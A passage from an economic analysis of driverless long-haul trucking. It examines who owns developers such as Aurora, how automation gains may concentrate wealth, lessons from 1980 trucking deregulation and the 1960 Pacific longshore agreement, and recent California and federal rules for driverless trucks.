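The same calculation applies to a driver's future pay. For a 45-year-old, 20 more years at $61,540 a year are worth about $836,000 today, discounted at 4%. The $198,000 loss estimated earlier for a driver who moves to a delivery van is almost a quarter of that.

Drivers can't sell a share of their future wages and spread the money over other investments, because they can quit and no buyer could legally force them to keep working. An investor who doubts that human driving has a future can sell any trucking shares the same afternoon, but a driver with the same doubts has to change careers.

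Uber owns a large stake in Aurora and has raised money on it without giving up the shares. In May 2025 it borrowed $1 billion at no interest, according to Alliance News' *Uber prices USD1 billion note offering linked to Aurora stock* (2025). In return for forgoing interest, lenders can exchange each $1,000 note for the value of about 118 Aurora shares, which pays off if the share price rises above $8.50. Uber still bears the risk, since it must repay the loan even if Aurora fails, but it has the use of $1 billion until 2028 on terms that no bank would offer a truck driver borrowing against 20 years of wages.

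Drivers could in principle insure themselves by buying shares in the companies that may replace them. If driverless trucks succeeded and Aurora's shares tripled, the gain on $99,000 of shares would cover the $198,000 loss. Few drivers have $99,000 to put into one risky company, and they would also have to buy at the right time. A driver who bought when Aurora reached the stock market in 2021 would have lost 60% of the investment by the end of 2025, but would still have had the job.

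### Who owns US shares

Most of the gains from higher share prices go to people who are already rich. In 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, the richest 1% of US households held about half of the shares and mutual funds that households own. The richest 10% held nearly 90%, and the poorer half of households held about 1%.

If households owned all of Aurora in these proportions, its $15 billion would come to about $5,800 per household in the top 1% and a little over $2 per household in the poorer half.

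These figures leave out workplace pensions, which spread ownership more widely. Pension funds directly hold roughly a tenth of US shares, and more through mutual funds. Workers whose plans give them individual investment accounts receive any gain themselves, but in a traditional plan that promises a fixed pension, most of the gain goes to the employer, who can contribute less. Either way, the amounts are small for any one worker. A driver with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the whole US market has less than $15 in Aurora.

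Foreign investors own a little under a fifth of US shares, so part of any gain leaves the country. So do some of the profits of foreign companies in the business, such as Sweden's Volvo.

### Who owns the developers

Aurora's ownership is easier to trace than most companies' because it must report its large shareholders. The table combines its two classes of shares, which have equal rights to profit. Founders and early investors hold mostly Class B shares, which carry ten votes each instead of one.

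| Owner (March 2026) | Share of stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| T. Rowe Price, a US fund manager | 13.2% | 5.5% |
| The three founders | 11.7% | 45.5% |
| Morgan Stanley, a US bank | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| Baillie Gifford, a Scottish fund manager | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Index Ventures, a venture capital firm | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Amazon | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Everyone else | 43.3% | 21.9% |

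Some of the figures for holdings come from older filings and may be out of date. The fund managers mostly invest other people's money, including retirement savings, so T. Rowe Price's 13% ultimately belongs to many savers.

Chief executive Chris Urmson holds 7.5% of the stock and 29.9% of the votes. At $7.50 a share, his stake is worth about $1.1 billion. He was paid $879,048 for 2025, and a one-dollar rise in the share price would add 167 times that amount to the value of his stake.

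Aurora's staff also hold a stake in the company. At the end of June 2026 they had rights to 118 million shares that they will receive if they stay, and options to buy another 80 million at an average of $2.25. Together these would make up about 9% of the company after the new shares were issued. Such awards combine labour income with capital income. Aurora granted 67 million of the promised shares in the first half of 2026, when they were worth an average of $4.53 each. If an engineer receives one of these shares when it is worth $7.50, $4.53 is pay for work and the other $2.97 is a capital gain in the economic sense, although the tax authorities treat that gain as wages.

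No truck maker holds more than 5% of either class of Aurora's shares. But Daimler Truck owns Torc, and Volvo has invested venture capital in Waabi, so some of the gains from those developers would go to the truck makers' shareholders. Kodiak went public in September 2025 through a merger that valued it at about $2.5 billion.

Carriers or other buyers will own most of the trucks once Aurora moves to its per-mile fee. Aurora also plans to offer "Hardware as a Service" with AUMOVIO, the German company that will make Aurora's next sensors and computers. Under this plan, a carrier could own the truck while AUMOVIO or its lenders finance the equipment on it. Most of the money invested in a driverless truck would then earn an ordinary return on machinery. Any windfall would come from the software, in which founders, staff and early investors have the largest stakes.

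### Where the investors' money has gone

So far the owners have received no profit. Aurora had accumulated losses of $5.67 billion by the end of June 2026, and its shareholders' returns have been poor compared with those on an index of software companies.

| Year | Aurora's net loss | $100 invested in Aurora in November 2021, at year end | Same sum in the software index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $755m | $117 | $90 |
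| 2022 | $1,723m | $13 | $59 |
| 2023 | $796m | $46 | $82 |
| 2024 | $748m | $66 | $104 |
| 2025 | $816m | $40 | $103 |

At $7.50 a share, the $100 would have recovered to about $78.

Uber has done little better. In late 2020 it gave Aurora its self-driving unit and $400 million in exchange for 26% of the company. FreightWaves' *Uber hands over autonomous driving unit to Aurora* put Aurora's value at $10 billion, which made the stake worth $2.6 billion on paper. At $7.50 a share, the stake is now worth about $2.4 billion, even though Aurora is worth 50% more than in 2020. Aurora has sold new shares to cover its losses and paid staff partly in shares, so each old share represents a smaller part of the company. The number of shares grew by 15% between the end of 2024 and June 2026 alone.

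Aurora's workers received 69% of its $513 million in operating costs in the first half of 2026: $247 million in cash pay and benefits and $106 million in shares. Most of the rest went to suppliers and landlords. At that pace Aurora pays its staff about $706 million a year, as much as 11,500 truck drivers earn at the industry's average pay. Its driverless trucks have replaced at most a few dozen drivers. The development of driverless trucks has so far moved income from investors to workers, though not to drivers. The median Aurora employee received $315,989 in 2025, about five times a driver's pay.

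Investors in some other developers lost almost everything. Embark Trucks went public in 2021 at a value of about $5 billion and sold itself in 2023 for about $71 million. TuSimple raised more than $1 billion in its 2021 share offering and gave up its US business within three years. An investor who put $100 into each of four developers and lost everything on three needs the fourth to quadruple just to break even. Some of the profit made by a successful developer's owners is therefore the reward that made people willing to fund the field, rather than a windfall.

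### Owner-operators as capital owners

Owner-operators earn income from both labour and capital. If an owner-operator clears $75,000 a year and could hire someone else to do the same driving for $60,000, the other $15,000 is a return on the truck and the business. Driverless trucks threaten both types of income at the same time.

The capital part can fall sharply. A truck, like a share, is worth the money it will earn, though over a shorter life. For example, a used truck with five years left at 100,000 miles a year might earn 20 cents a mile after fuel, repairs, insurance and a normal wage for its driver. At a discount rate of 8%, those earnings are worth about $80,000. If cheaper driverless trucking lowers freight rates by five cents a mile, or about 2%, the truck's value falls to about $60,000. An owner who owes $65,000 on it goes from having $15,000 of equity to owing $5,000 more than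 the truck is worth.

Actual losses would probably be smaller, because the owner can move the truck to a route that driverless trucks don't serve, or sell it to someone who will. Demand from other buyers, including local carriers, limits how far the price can fall, but many owner-operators could try to sell at the same time, which would push it down. The business itself is often worth little without its owner, because customers pay mostly for the owner's work.

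An owner-operator is less diversified than an employee who drives the same route. Both may lose pay when freight rates fall, but the owner-operator may lose savings at the same time.

An owner-operator with a driverless truck would have a very good business while such trucks are scarce. The owner would make a normal profit of six cents a mile plus a saving of 18 cents. Over 225,000 miles a year, that comes to $54,000, which is close to a driver's wage, and the owner wouldn't have to drive. Once competition forces carriers to pass the saving on to shippers, the profit would fall to six cents a mile, or $13,500 a year.

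Small operators would find it hard to buy driverless trucks, mostly because of their scale. The truck costs about $200,000 before any sensors, and a lender will want security from an owner whose old truck is losing value. A driverless truck also needs steady freight around the clock, and an owner with one truck has no income while it is in the workshop. The announced orders are for 500 and 75 trucks. Aurora expects partners to offer financing and leasing, which might eventually let small operators in, but they would still compete with large fleets that can spread the risk of a breakdown over hundreds of trucks.

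### Why higher returns concentrate wealth

Expected future profits raise share prices, which makes shareholders wealthier immediately. Income also becomes wealth more slowly, through saving. *Uneven Growth* (2022), by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, explains how this slower process is connected to automation. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes the connection as a generalisation of r − g, the economist Thomas Piketty's gap between the return on wealth and economic growth.

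Automation increases the demand for capital. In the simple task model, the supply of capital was either fixed or unlimited at an unchanged return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo assume a case in between, where people hold more capital only if it keeps paying a higher return. The return on wealth therefore stays higher even in the long run, and wages gain less than they would if the supply of capital were unlimited. People who already have wealth can then build it up faster, while those who live on wages may see little improvement.

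A stripped-down version shows the effect. Everyone earns the same wage and the economy doesn't grow. Each household's wealth, including the value of its future wages, grows at r − ρ a year, where r is the return and ρ measures how impatient the household is to spend. Every year a fraction p of households lose their savings, for instance when an heir spends a fortune, and start again with only their wages. Once the economy settles down,

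capital's share of income = (r − ρ)/p

and the richest fraction q of households receives

share of income = q^(1 − capital's share)

With a return r of 5%, ρ at 3% and p at 5%, capital's share is 40% and the richest 1% receive 6.3% of all income. If automation raises the return to 5.25%, capital's share rises to 45% and the richest 1% receive 7.9%. This small increase in the return has a large effect because it compounds for as long as a family keeps its fortune. The real US figures are much higher, partly because wages differ, but they move in the same direction.

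Moll, Rachel and Restrepo conclude that automation throughout the economy explains part of the rise in US income and wealth inequality. Trucking can add very little to this effect, because the exposed wages are less than 0.1% of national income. In the example, even raising capital's share by 0.1 percentage points would lift the top 1%'s share only from 6.31% to 6.34%.

Returns also differ between people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assigns households returns that vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and a household that does well one year tends to do well the next. Over 20 years, $100,000 grows to $265,000 at 5% a year and to $673,000 at 10%. The simulated top 1% end up with about 24% of all wealth, compared with about 31% for the actual top 1% in the Federal Reserve's accounts. The simulation's inequality results depend mainly on how widely returns vary.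 Driverless trucking has already produced returns this uneven, since Embark's shareholders lost almost everything while Aurora's founders hold stakes worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

### Households with few assets

A fall in pay hurts a household much less if the household also owns some of the capital that gains from the fall. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, builds a model around this difference in ownership. "Incomplete markets" means that people can't insure against every risk. In this model, they can't insure against their skills losing value, so they can only save.

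A household's income in the model is

income = R × savings + w × e × h

The last three terms are the wage per unit of work, the household's skill and the amount of paid work that automation leaves for people with that skill. R is the return on savings, which includes the part of automation's extra profit that belongs to domestic households:

R = r + θ × (automation profit ÷ capital stock)

Here r is the ordinary return on capital and θ is the domestic households' share of that profit.

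If automation profit equals 1% of the capital stock and domestic households own 60% of it, then R is 0.6 percentage points above r. A low-skilled household with $10,000 in savings would gain $60 from this extra return. If its pay fell by $5,000, it would need about $833,000 in savings for the extra return to make up the loss.

Bayraktar compares two scenarios. In the adverse one, total consumption and the capital stock end up lower than without automation. Low-skilled workers are highly exposed, automation makes it harder to move up to skilled work, old equipment loses its value quickly, and households own less of the new profit. In the other, automation raises productivity more and does less damage, and output, consumption and capital rise.

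Total consumption can rise even when some households consume less. For example, if 60 low-skilled households each consume $3,000 less and 40 other households each consume $6,000 more, the total rises by $60,000. This can happen in the model whenever low-skilled pay falls, because households with few savings live almost entirely on their pay.

In the model's adverse scenario, the degree of automation that firms choose leaves only about a fifth of low-skilled work, so the wage per unit would have to rise fivefold to keep those workers' pay the same. Bayraktar chose the values behind this scenario as a stress test and did not estimate them. If automation instead helps people move into skilled work, consumption rises substantially. A rough comparison with current US data puts the economy near the boundary between the two scenarios, which gives little indication of which side it will end up on.

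Bayraktar's model fixes the price of capital at one, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* values shares at the cost of the capital behind them, so neither includes the jump in share prices described above. That jump is the quickest way for an expected profit to become wealth, and by leaving it out, both may understate how early the gap between owners and workers opens.

### Competition and wider ownership

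Rival suppliers may bring the high returns down, which is the most important objection to this argument. In the share-price example, competition that ends the profit after ten years cuts the supplier's value by about half. The share price may already reflect this. If it doesn't, the shares will fall later and people who bought at the high price will lose money, while the founders and staff who sold to them will keep the proceeds.

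Part of a developer's rise in value may also come at the expense of other owners of capital. Railway shareholders would lose if freight moved to driverless trucks, and so would the owners of ordinary trucks. Counting only the winning developers' gains would therefore overstate how much richer capital owners have become as a group.

Ownership could also spread if more people save through pensions and index funds or receive shares from their employer. In Bayraktar's model, a larger domestic share of automation profit raises the return on everyone's savings, but a household without savings gains nothing from this. At a return of 4% after inflation, a driver would need about $319,000 in shares to replace the $12,760 a year they would lose by switching to a job driving a delivery van.

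Equal ownership would still leave most of that gap, because the gains would be spread over the whole country while the losses fall on a few hundred thousand people. An equal split of Aurora's $15 billion among US households would give each about $115.

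## What deregulation and containers did to freight workers' pay

Large groups of American freight workers lost a strong position twice in the last century. Congress opened trucking to competition in 1980, and drivers' pay fell for years afterwards. Longshoremen on the Pacific docks sold their work rules to employers in 1960, shortly before containers replaced most of the manual work of loading ships. Trucks still needed drivers after deregulation, unlike after automation, but deregulation made drivers much cheaper to employ. It therefore shows what happens to savings on drivers' pay when every carrier can make them.

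### How the rules held up drivers' pay

From 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a federal agency, decided who could haul most freight between states. A newcomer had to show that existing carriers couldn't meet the need, and the ICC usually refused anyone who would take business from them. According to Moore's *Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*, the ICC's certificates were so narrow that a carrier allowed to take tiles to a city often could not bring anything back. Carriers set rates jointly through "rate bureaus", with immunity from antitrust law.

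These rules suited the drivers' union, the Teamsters. From 1964 one national contract covered hundreds of carriers, so a pay rise applied to all of them at once. The carriers could raise their rates together to cover it, and no non-union firm could enter the market and undercut them. Some farm goods were exempt from the rules, which allows a rough estimate of how much the rules raised prices. Hauling cooked poultry, which the ICC regulated, cost nearly 50% more than hauling fresh poultry, which was exempt.

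Owners shared in the gains from regulation. Rose (1988) reports in *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* that the average price of an ICC certificate in samples of sales was about $500,000 in the mid-1970s and $15,000 in 1982. Buyers were paying for the future profits of a protected business, much as investors in a driverless-truck developer pay for future profits now. Those who still held a certificate in 1980 lost nearly all of its value, while earlier owners who had sold theirs kept the money.

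The ICC began to let in more carriers in the late 1970s, and the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made the change law. The number of interstate carriers rose from 16,000 in 1975 to more than 33,000 in 1985. Most of the new ones were non-union. Non-union wages were 25% to 35% below union wages, and labour made up about 60% of a carrier's costs, so a newcomer with the same truck and the same fuel bill could haul a load for 15% to 21% less. (At Aurora's planned fee, a driverless truck would save a carrier about 9.5%.)

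### Rose's estimate of the drivers' share

Nancy Rose, an economist then at MIT, tried to measure how owners and drivers had divided the profits of regulation. To estimate the owners' share, *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose 1985) examined how trucking companies' share prices responded to news of deregulation. The announcements cut expected profits by 8% to 19% of the firms' value. Investors evidently thought the rules had been worth a good deal to shareholders.

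Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, compared the wages of union and non-union drivers before and after deregulation, adjusting for differences between the workers. If union drivers had been receiving part of a monopoly profit, their pay should have fallen when the profit disappeared, while the pay of non-union drivers and drivers outside the regulated industry should have changed much less. The results fit this fairly well. The union premium fell from 50% to less than 30%, which cost union workers $950 million to $1.6 billion a year, and Rose found no significant sign that other drivers had been sharing in the profits.

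Rose concluded that union workers had received two-thirds to three-quarters of the total. This implies a total of roughly $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion a year, with $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion going to the owners. Deregulation therefore took more money from labour than from owners.

Hirsch (1993), in *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings*, questioned whether the drivers' part was really worker rent. Using monthly household surveys from 1983 to 1990, Hirsch found a much smaller premium in estimates that followed the same people over time. This suggests that union carriers had been hiring better drivers, who would have earned more than average anywhere. Hirsch guessed that driver quality explained perhaps half of the remaining premium.

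This weakens any claim about how large the rent was, but it matters less for Rose's main result, which is based on the fall in the union premium. For driver quality to explain that fall, and not just a constant pay gap, the best drivers would have had to leave union jobs in large numbers just as the rules changed, even though those jobs were still the best-paid in the industry.

### Union membership and pay after 1980

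Engel (1998), in *Competition drives the trucking industry*, found that 62% of for-hire truckers belonged to a union in 1973, 30% in 1984 and 23% in 1996. Moore put union membership among drivers and warehouse workers together at 13% by 2002.

Truckers' real hourly earnings fell by 40% between 1978 and 1996, according to Engel, compared with 13% for all private-sector workers. This was a loss of about 31% relative to everyone else. Deregulation caused only part of the decline, because a deep recession began at almost the same time and the mix of jobs shifted towards truckload carriers, which had always paid less. Non-union carriers were also more likely to pay by the mile, which left delays unpaid.

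The evidence conflicts on which drivers suffered most. Rose found that the union premium shrank. Belzer (1994), in *Paying the Toll*, found that it grew, from 14% in 1977 to 24% in 1990, because average earnings fell by 20% at large unionised general-freight carriers and by 29% at non-union ones. *Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry* also used company data, and found that pay hardly changed at surviving union firms but was affected much more at non-union firms. But Hirsch (1988), in *Trucking Regulation, Unionization, and Labor Earnings*, found that non-union drivers' pay moved with that of similar non-union workers elsewhere.

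Much of the conflict probably arises because company accounts cover only the carriers that survived. By the Teamsters' count, which Belzer reports, 140 large general-freight carriers that had employed 175,022 people went out of business. The accounts do not show the pay cut taken by a driver who lost a job at one of them and moved to a non-union truckload carrier. In 1991 unionised less-than-truckload carriers paid an average of 35.8 cents a mile and non-union truckload carriers 23.1 cents, so that driver would have lost about 35% per mile. This is close to the 33% that displaced transport and utility workers in Pennsylvania were still losing after five years.

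The lower pay has lasted. Long-distance truckers earned less on average than residential construction workers between 2006 and 2024, according to Marketplace's *Is long-haul trucking really facing a driver shortage?* (2024). *The Churn* (2025), from the owner-operators' association OOIDA, gives a plausible reason: a carrier that raises pay can't pass the cost on to shippers, because another carrier will undercut it. Before 1980, rate bureaus protected carriers from such undercutting at the shippers' expense.

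Some workers did gain. Trucking added 586,000 jobs between 1980 and 1994, and many went to people whom the old system had kept out. The economist James Peoples notes that competitive pressure made racial and other discrimination less common in hiring for the well-paid long-distance jobs. A worker who left a worse job for trucking in 1985 was better off, even though the same work had paid far more in 1975.

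### Did the owners keep the difference?

| Group | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Real hourly pay, 1978–96 (Engel) | −40% |
| Truckload shippers | Real rates, 1977–82 (Moore) | About −25% |
| Less-than-truckload shippers | Real rates per mile, deregulation to the 1990s (Winston) | At least −35% |
| Less-than-truckload carriers | Real operating costs per mile, same period (Winston) | −35% |
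| Large general-freight carriers | Return on owners' equity, 1977–90 (Belzer) | −22% |

The carriers' owners did not keep the savings. Winston (1998), in *U.S. Industry Adjustment to Economic Deregulation*, found that less-than-truckload costs and rates had fallen by about the same proportion, which means carriers passed nearly all of the savings on to customers. Their profits were slightly lower than they would have been under regulation. Winston also reports that truckload rates and costs fell by at least 75%, but this overstates the savings because truckload carriers had stopped taking the small shipments that cost most to handle. Failures of regulated carriers rose from 200 to 250 a year before the Act to 2,297 in 1991.

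Belzer, a critic of deregulation, and Winston, a supporter, agree that shippers gained from it but disagree about how much of that gain came at workers' expense. Belzer puts the share at 83%, while Winston calls labour's losses a "modest fraction" of what consumers gained.

The evidence for the 83% figure is weak. It comes from *The Economic Effects of Surface Freight Deregulation* (Winston, Corsi and colleagues, 1990), which attributes 83% of shippers' gains from truck deregulation to lower rates and 17% to faster service. Lower rates need not mean lower wages, since carriers also cut their empty miles and took more direct routes. Belzer supports the figure by comparing truckers' $77 billion of lost earnings between 1978 and 1990 with shippers' $94 billion of gains, which gives almost the same ratio. But the $77 billion includes the whole fall in truckers' real pay, and manufacturing workers'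 pay was falling too. Belzer's own tables put the loss at about $54,000 per trucking worker, $39,000 of it beyond what manufacturing workers lost. That excess alone totals about $56 billion, or 60% of the shippers' gain.

Rose's figures give a much lower share. In 1986 dollars, Rose puts union workers' losses at $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion a year, and shippers gained about $8.6 billion, so the workers' loss was 11% to 21% of the shippers' gain. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out non-union drivers, while the 60% estimate attributes to deregulation everything that went wrong in trucking but not in manufacturing. The true share is likely between the two.

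Shippers are businesses, so their gain could still have ended up as capital income outside trucking. Winston counts them as consumers, and Belzer names large manufacturers as the main winners. These estimates use freight rates, not shop prices, so they don't show how much of the gain reached households. Competition among manufacturers and among retailers should have passed a good part of it on to them, as with savings from driverless trucks.

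### Railways in the same years

Congress also deregulated the railways in 1980, with very different results for workers. Railway employees' real hourly earnings rose by 20% between 1975 and 1985, according to Rose's 1988 survey, while employment at the large railways fell by 8% a year after 1980. The companies bought out many workers with severance pay or early retirement. Freight rates per ton-mile fell by 18% between 1980 and 1985, yet the industry's real operating income was 160% higher in 1985 than in 1975.

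Truckers as a group kept their jobs but earned less, unlike railway workers, whose pay held up as their numbers fell. The obvious difference between the industries is that anyone with a truck could compete with a union carrier, but hardly anyone could build a rival railway and staff it with non-union workers. Railway owners therefore had profits that newcomers couldn't compete away, and rail unions could still bargain over them. A supplier of driving systems is more like a railway than a trucking company in this respect, because years of research and a long safety record protect it from new competitors.

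### The longshore agreement of 1960

Pacific coast longshoremen had even more bargaining power than railway workers. Their union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), represented them in every major port on the coast and helped run the hiring halls that assigned the work. Its rules capped the load in a cargo sling at 2,100 pounds, set a minimum gang size, and required longshoremen to restack goods that truckers had already stacked. These rules created extra work and, once containers arrived, would have wasted much of the new equipment.

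Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, the union let employers scrap most of these rules and bring in machines as they liked. In return, the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargained for shipping lines and terminal companies, promised not to lay off any fully registered longshoreman. It also agreed to put about $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, for a total of $29 million including an earlier payment. About $3 million a year went to retirement and related benefits. The other $2 million backed a guarantee of weekly earnings if machines reduced the work.

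A man who retired at the normal age of 65 with 25 years' service received a bonus of $7,920 on top of his pension, or roughly 1.4 years of full-time pay at the base wage of about $2.80 an hour. Those who left at 62 could draw the bonus early as a monthly income. By comparison, the displaced truck driver in the earlier example loses the equivalent of 3.2 years' pay.

The new rules cost the employers little. At $2.80 an hour, $5 million a year would have paid about 900 full-time men, on a coast with well over ten thousand registered longshoremen, so the employers would gain if the rules saved even a tenth of the labour. The employers saved much more than that, at first mostly by handling ordinary cargo with bigger loads and smaller gangs, because containers did not dominate the trade until later. Trade grew so quickly that the guarantee of earnings was never needed, and in 1966 the fully registered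 men shared out the unspent money.

Over the next two decades the number of longshoremen fell, largely through retirement, while those who remained became some of the best-paid manual workers in the country. Full-time ILWU longshoremen now typically earn well over $100,000 a year. Shipping lines also gained, though they had to spend heavily on ships and cranes, and they passed part of the saving on to shippers through rate wars on the container routes.

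The agreement did much less for everyone outside the fully registered group. "B men", who were offered work only after the registered men, and casual workers, who came last, had no claim on the fund. Among the registered men, the young were protected from layoffs but were decades away from the retirement money. Future longshoremen had no say in an agreement that gave up jobs they might have held. The work of packing and unpacking containers also moved inland to warehouses with cheaper labour, which helped cause a 134-day strike in 1971–72. The settlement added a weekly pay guarantee, which covered fewer hours for B men.

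The gains also did not reach the port truckers who haul the same containers, who are among the worst-paid drivers in Viscelli's figures. Containers raised the value of both groups' output, but only the longshoremen could delay a ship by stopping work.

### Recent port contracts

The two coasts now treat automation differently. On the Pacific coast, the ILWU agreed in 2008 that employers could automate terminals, and in return secured maintenance work on the new machines for its members. Several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated much of their container handling. The 2023 contract kept the employers' right to automate and raised pay by 32% over six years. Much as in the 1960 agreement, the union accepts the machines and its members receive part of the savings.

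The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, has mostly tried to keep automated equipment out. It closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. The six-year contract that its members ratified in February 2025 raises base pay by 62%, from $39 to $63 an hour. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and allows semi-automated cranes only under certain conditions, including roughly one new worker for each added crane. The staffing rule protects jobs, but it also removes much of the reason to buy the cranes, so there are smaller savings for employers and workers to share.

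In both contracts, workers' pay depended more on their ability to close a port than on what a crane could do.

### How driverless trucks compare

| | Trucking after 1980 | Pacific docks after 1960 | Driverless long-haul trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union coverage | About 60%, falling to 25% by 1990 | Nearly complete | Low at truckload carriers, higher in less-than-truckload and parcels |
| Workers' power to halt freight | Lost once non-union carriers could take the load | Very high | Low for most drivers |
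| Speed of change | Rates and union pay fell within about five years | About two decades | A few years on a busy route, much longer nationally |
| Who controls the new method | Anyone with a truck | Employers bargaining as one group | A handful of suppliers |

For most long-haul drivers, deregulation in 1980 is a better comparison than containers. FreightWaves' *Why most of America's 2 million long-haul truck drivers aren't unionized* traces their weak position to deregulation. If one truckload carrier's drivers strike, the shipper can call any of thousands of other carriers. A driverless fleet would weaken a strike further because it would keep running. Its remote specialists may be the workers best placed to stop it. If each looks after ten trucks, 30 specialists on a shift could halt 300 trucks.

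Deregulation is good evidence that carriers will pass on to shippers nearly all of any saving that their rivals also have, probably within several years. It does not help predict the supplier's fee, because in 1980 no one owned the right to employ cheaper drivers, so no one could charge carriers for it by the mile. If one company had controlled all the non-union labour, it could have priced that labour just below the union wage and kept most of what shippers gained. Deregulation also does not help predict the number of driving jobs, which grew after 1980 because cheaper freight still needed drivers.

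The dockworkers' experience shows that workers can win compensation when machines threaten their jobs, provided that they can stop the work and that they settle before the machines have made them unnecessary. It is not evidence that employers will share the gain with workers who lack that power, and even on the docks the B men and casuals got very little. Fast-growing trade also made it less costly for employers to keep their promise of no layoffs, and growth is unlikely to help long-haul drivers as much.

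The closest match to the longshoremen is Viscelli's group of 83,000 linehaul drivers, many of whom are in a union. Customers of a large parcel company can't easily work around a strike, so these drivers might well be able to get paid for accepting driverless trucks. But a union carrier that paid them would have to compete with non-union carriers that could use the same trucks without making such payments. The Teamsters lost most of their position in the industry after 1980 to rivals with that kind of cost advantage.

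## Policies that change who gains

Most long-haul drivers can't halt freight the way the Pacific longshoremen could, so bargaining alone is unlikely to win them payment for accepting driverless trucks. Governments could still change who gains by restricting driverless operation, taxing it, compensating the drivers, or spreading ownership of the companies that profit.

### Rules on driverless operation

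A rule that requires a person in the cab, or keeps driverless trucks off a road, leaves the work and the pay with drivers and costs the government almost nothing. Suppliers and early carriers lose the saving at first, because human-driven trucks still set freight rates, and shippers lose it later.

California was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) sets out the new rules. A developer must test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. It must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument,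 backed by evidence, that the system is safe. At least 200,000 of the million miles must be in California, according to the law firm Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can refuse a deployment permit if it sees an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

Ten trucks driving as much as Aurora's busiest ones could cover a million miles in under six months. But by June 2026 Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles in total, too few to complete the second phase even if California counted them all. Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits in August 2026 (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). These permits require a safety driver behind the wheel, so no California trucker has yet lost work to the new rules.

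The Teamsters sued on procedural grounds on 5 August, days before the DMV issued the permits. California agencies must publish a full economic assessment of any rule with costs or benefits above $50 million in its first year. According to Riquelmy, in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*, the DMV put the cost at $5.8 million, while the union puts it at almost $288 million directly and $576 million with indirect effects. The union's figure consists of money that developers would spend in California on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians, so the union could win without proving that any driver will lose a job.

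The job claims in the Teamsters' complaint are much weaker. It says the rules could "eventually wipe out" the jobs of more than 200,000 employee drivers. In 2023, KQED cited Teamsters officials for a similar number of commercial truck drivers of all kinds in the state, so the figure includes local drivers. If one in five is a long-haul driver, as the National Academies estimate for the country, about 40,000 jobs are exposed. Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* reports that a similar number of self-employed drivers could bring the total to 400,000 or more. Yet Bureau of Labor Statistics figures imply only about 156,000 self-employed heavy-truck drivers in the whole country. The Bureau classifies incorporated owner-operators as employees, but including them can hardly close the gap.

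The DMV's position, that the rules would eliminate no jobs, is reasonable for the first year and implausible for the long run.

The case was still pending in late August. The state's next governor, who takes office in January 2027, could also reverse the rules. Teamsters California (2026) say that Xavier Becerra, as a candidate, promised to reverse them.

### A person in the cab

The union has also sought a law requiring a trained person aboard every heavy driverless truck. The California legislature passed such a bill in 2023 and, Heavy Duty Trucking reported, another in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. His business office warned in 2023 that such a law would drive developers out of the state. In a poll the Teamsters cite, four in five California voters supported a human safety operator in all self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles.

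Such a law would make the technology nearly worthless to a carrier, which would have to pay for both the driving system and the person it was meant to replace. If federal limits on working hours applied to that person, the truck would also have to stop while they rested, so the carrier would gain no extra miles.

A federal rule about roadside breakdowns nearly had the same effect by accident. When a truck stops on a highway, someone must set out reflective triangles or flares around it, which is impossible with nobody aboard. In 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The federal trucking regulator refused in December 2024 (FMCSA (2024)) because the companies had not provided enough data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption that would also cover other carriers,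 according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Trucks Get Green Light for Flashing Amber Brake Lights*, a brief summary of federal notices, reports that the regulator has since granted it. If that is right, the main federal obstacle to running trucks with nobody aboard is gone for now.

### The BUILD America 250 Act

Congress has considered putting national rules for driverless trucks into a five-year transport funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to Particle News' *House Committee Approves Federal Framework for Autonomous Trucks*. *The BUILD America 250 Act*, by the law firm Sidley, gives the fullest account of the truck provisions. Manufacturers would use a safety case to self-certify that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones, and would take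 on the driver's legal duties while the system drives. Trucks carrying hazardous materials would still need a person aboard, and the bill would permit cab-mounted beacons.

The bill would also require remote assistants and dispatchers to work in the United States. Remote assistance costs about 10 cents per driverless mile in the earlier breakdown, and nearly all of that is wages. The requirement would stop suppliers from moving that labour income abroad.

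The bill's effect on state rules is less clear. Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking* describes it as replacing varying state rules with national standards. Sidley reads it more narrowly, as confirming an existing power that lets the Department of Transportation strike down stricter state rules case by case, if a rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or burdens interstate commerce too heavily. Regulators have rarely used that power. Sidley's reading is more convincing because it rests on the wording of the statute. Under that reading, California could keep strict rules unless the federal government challenged them.

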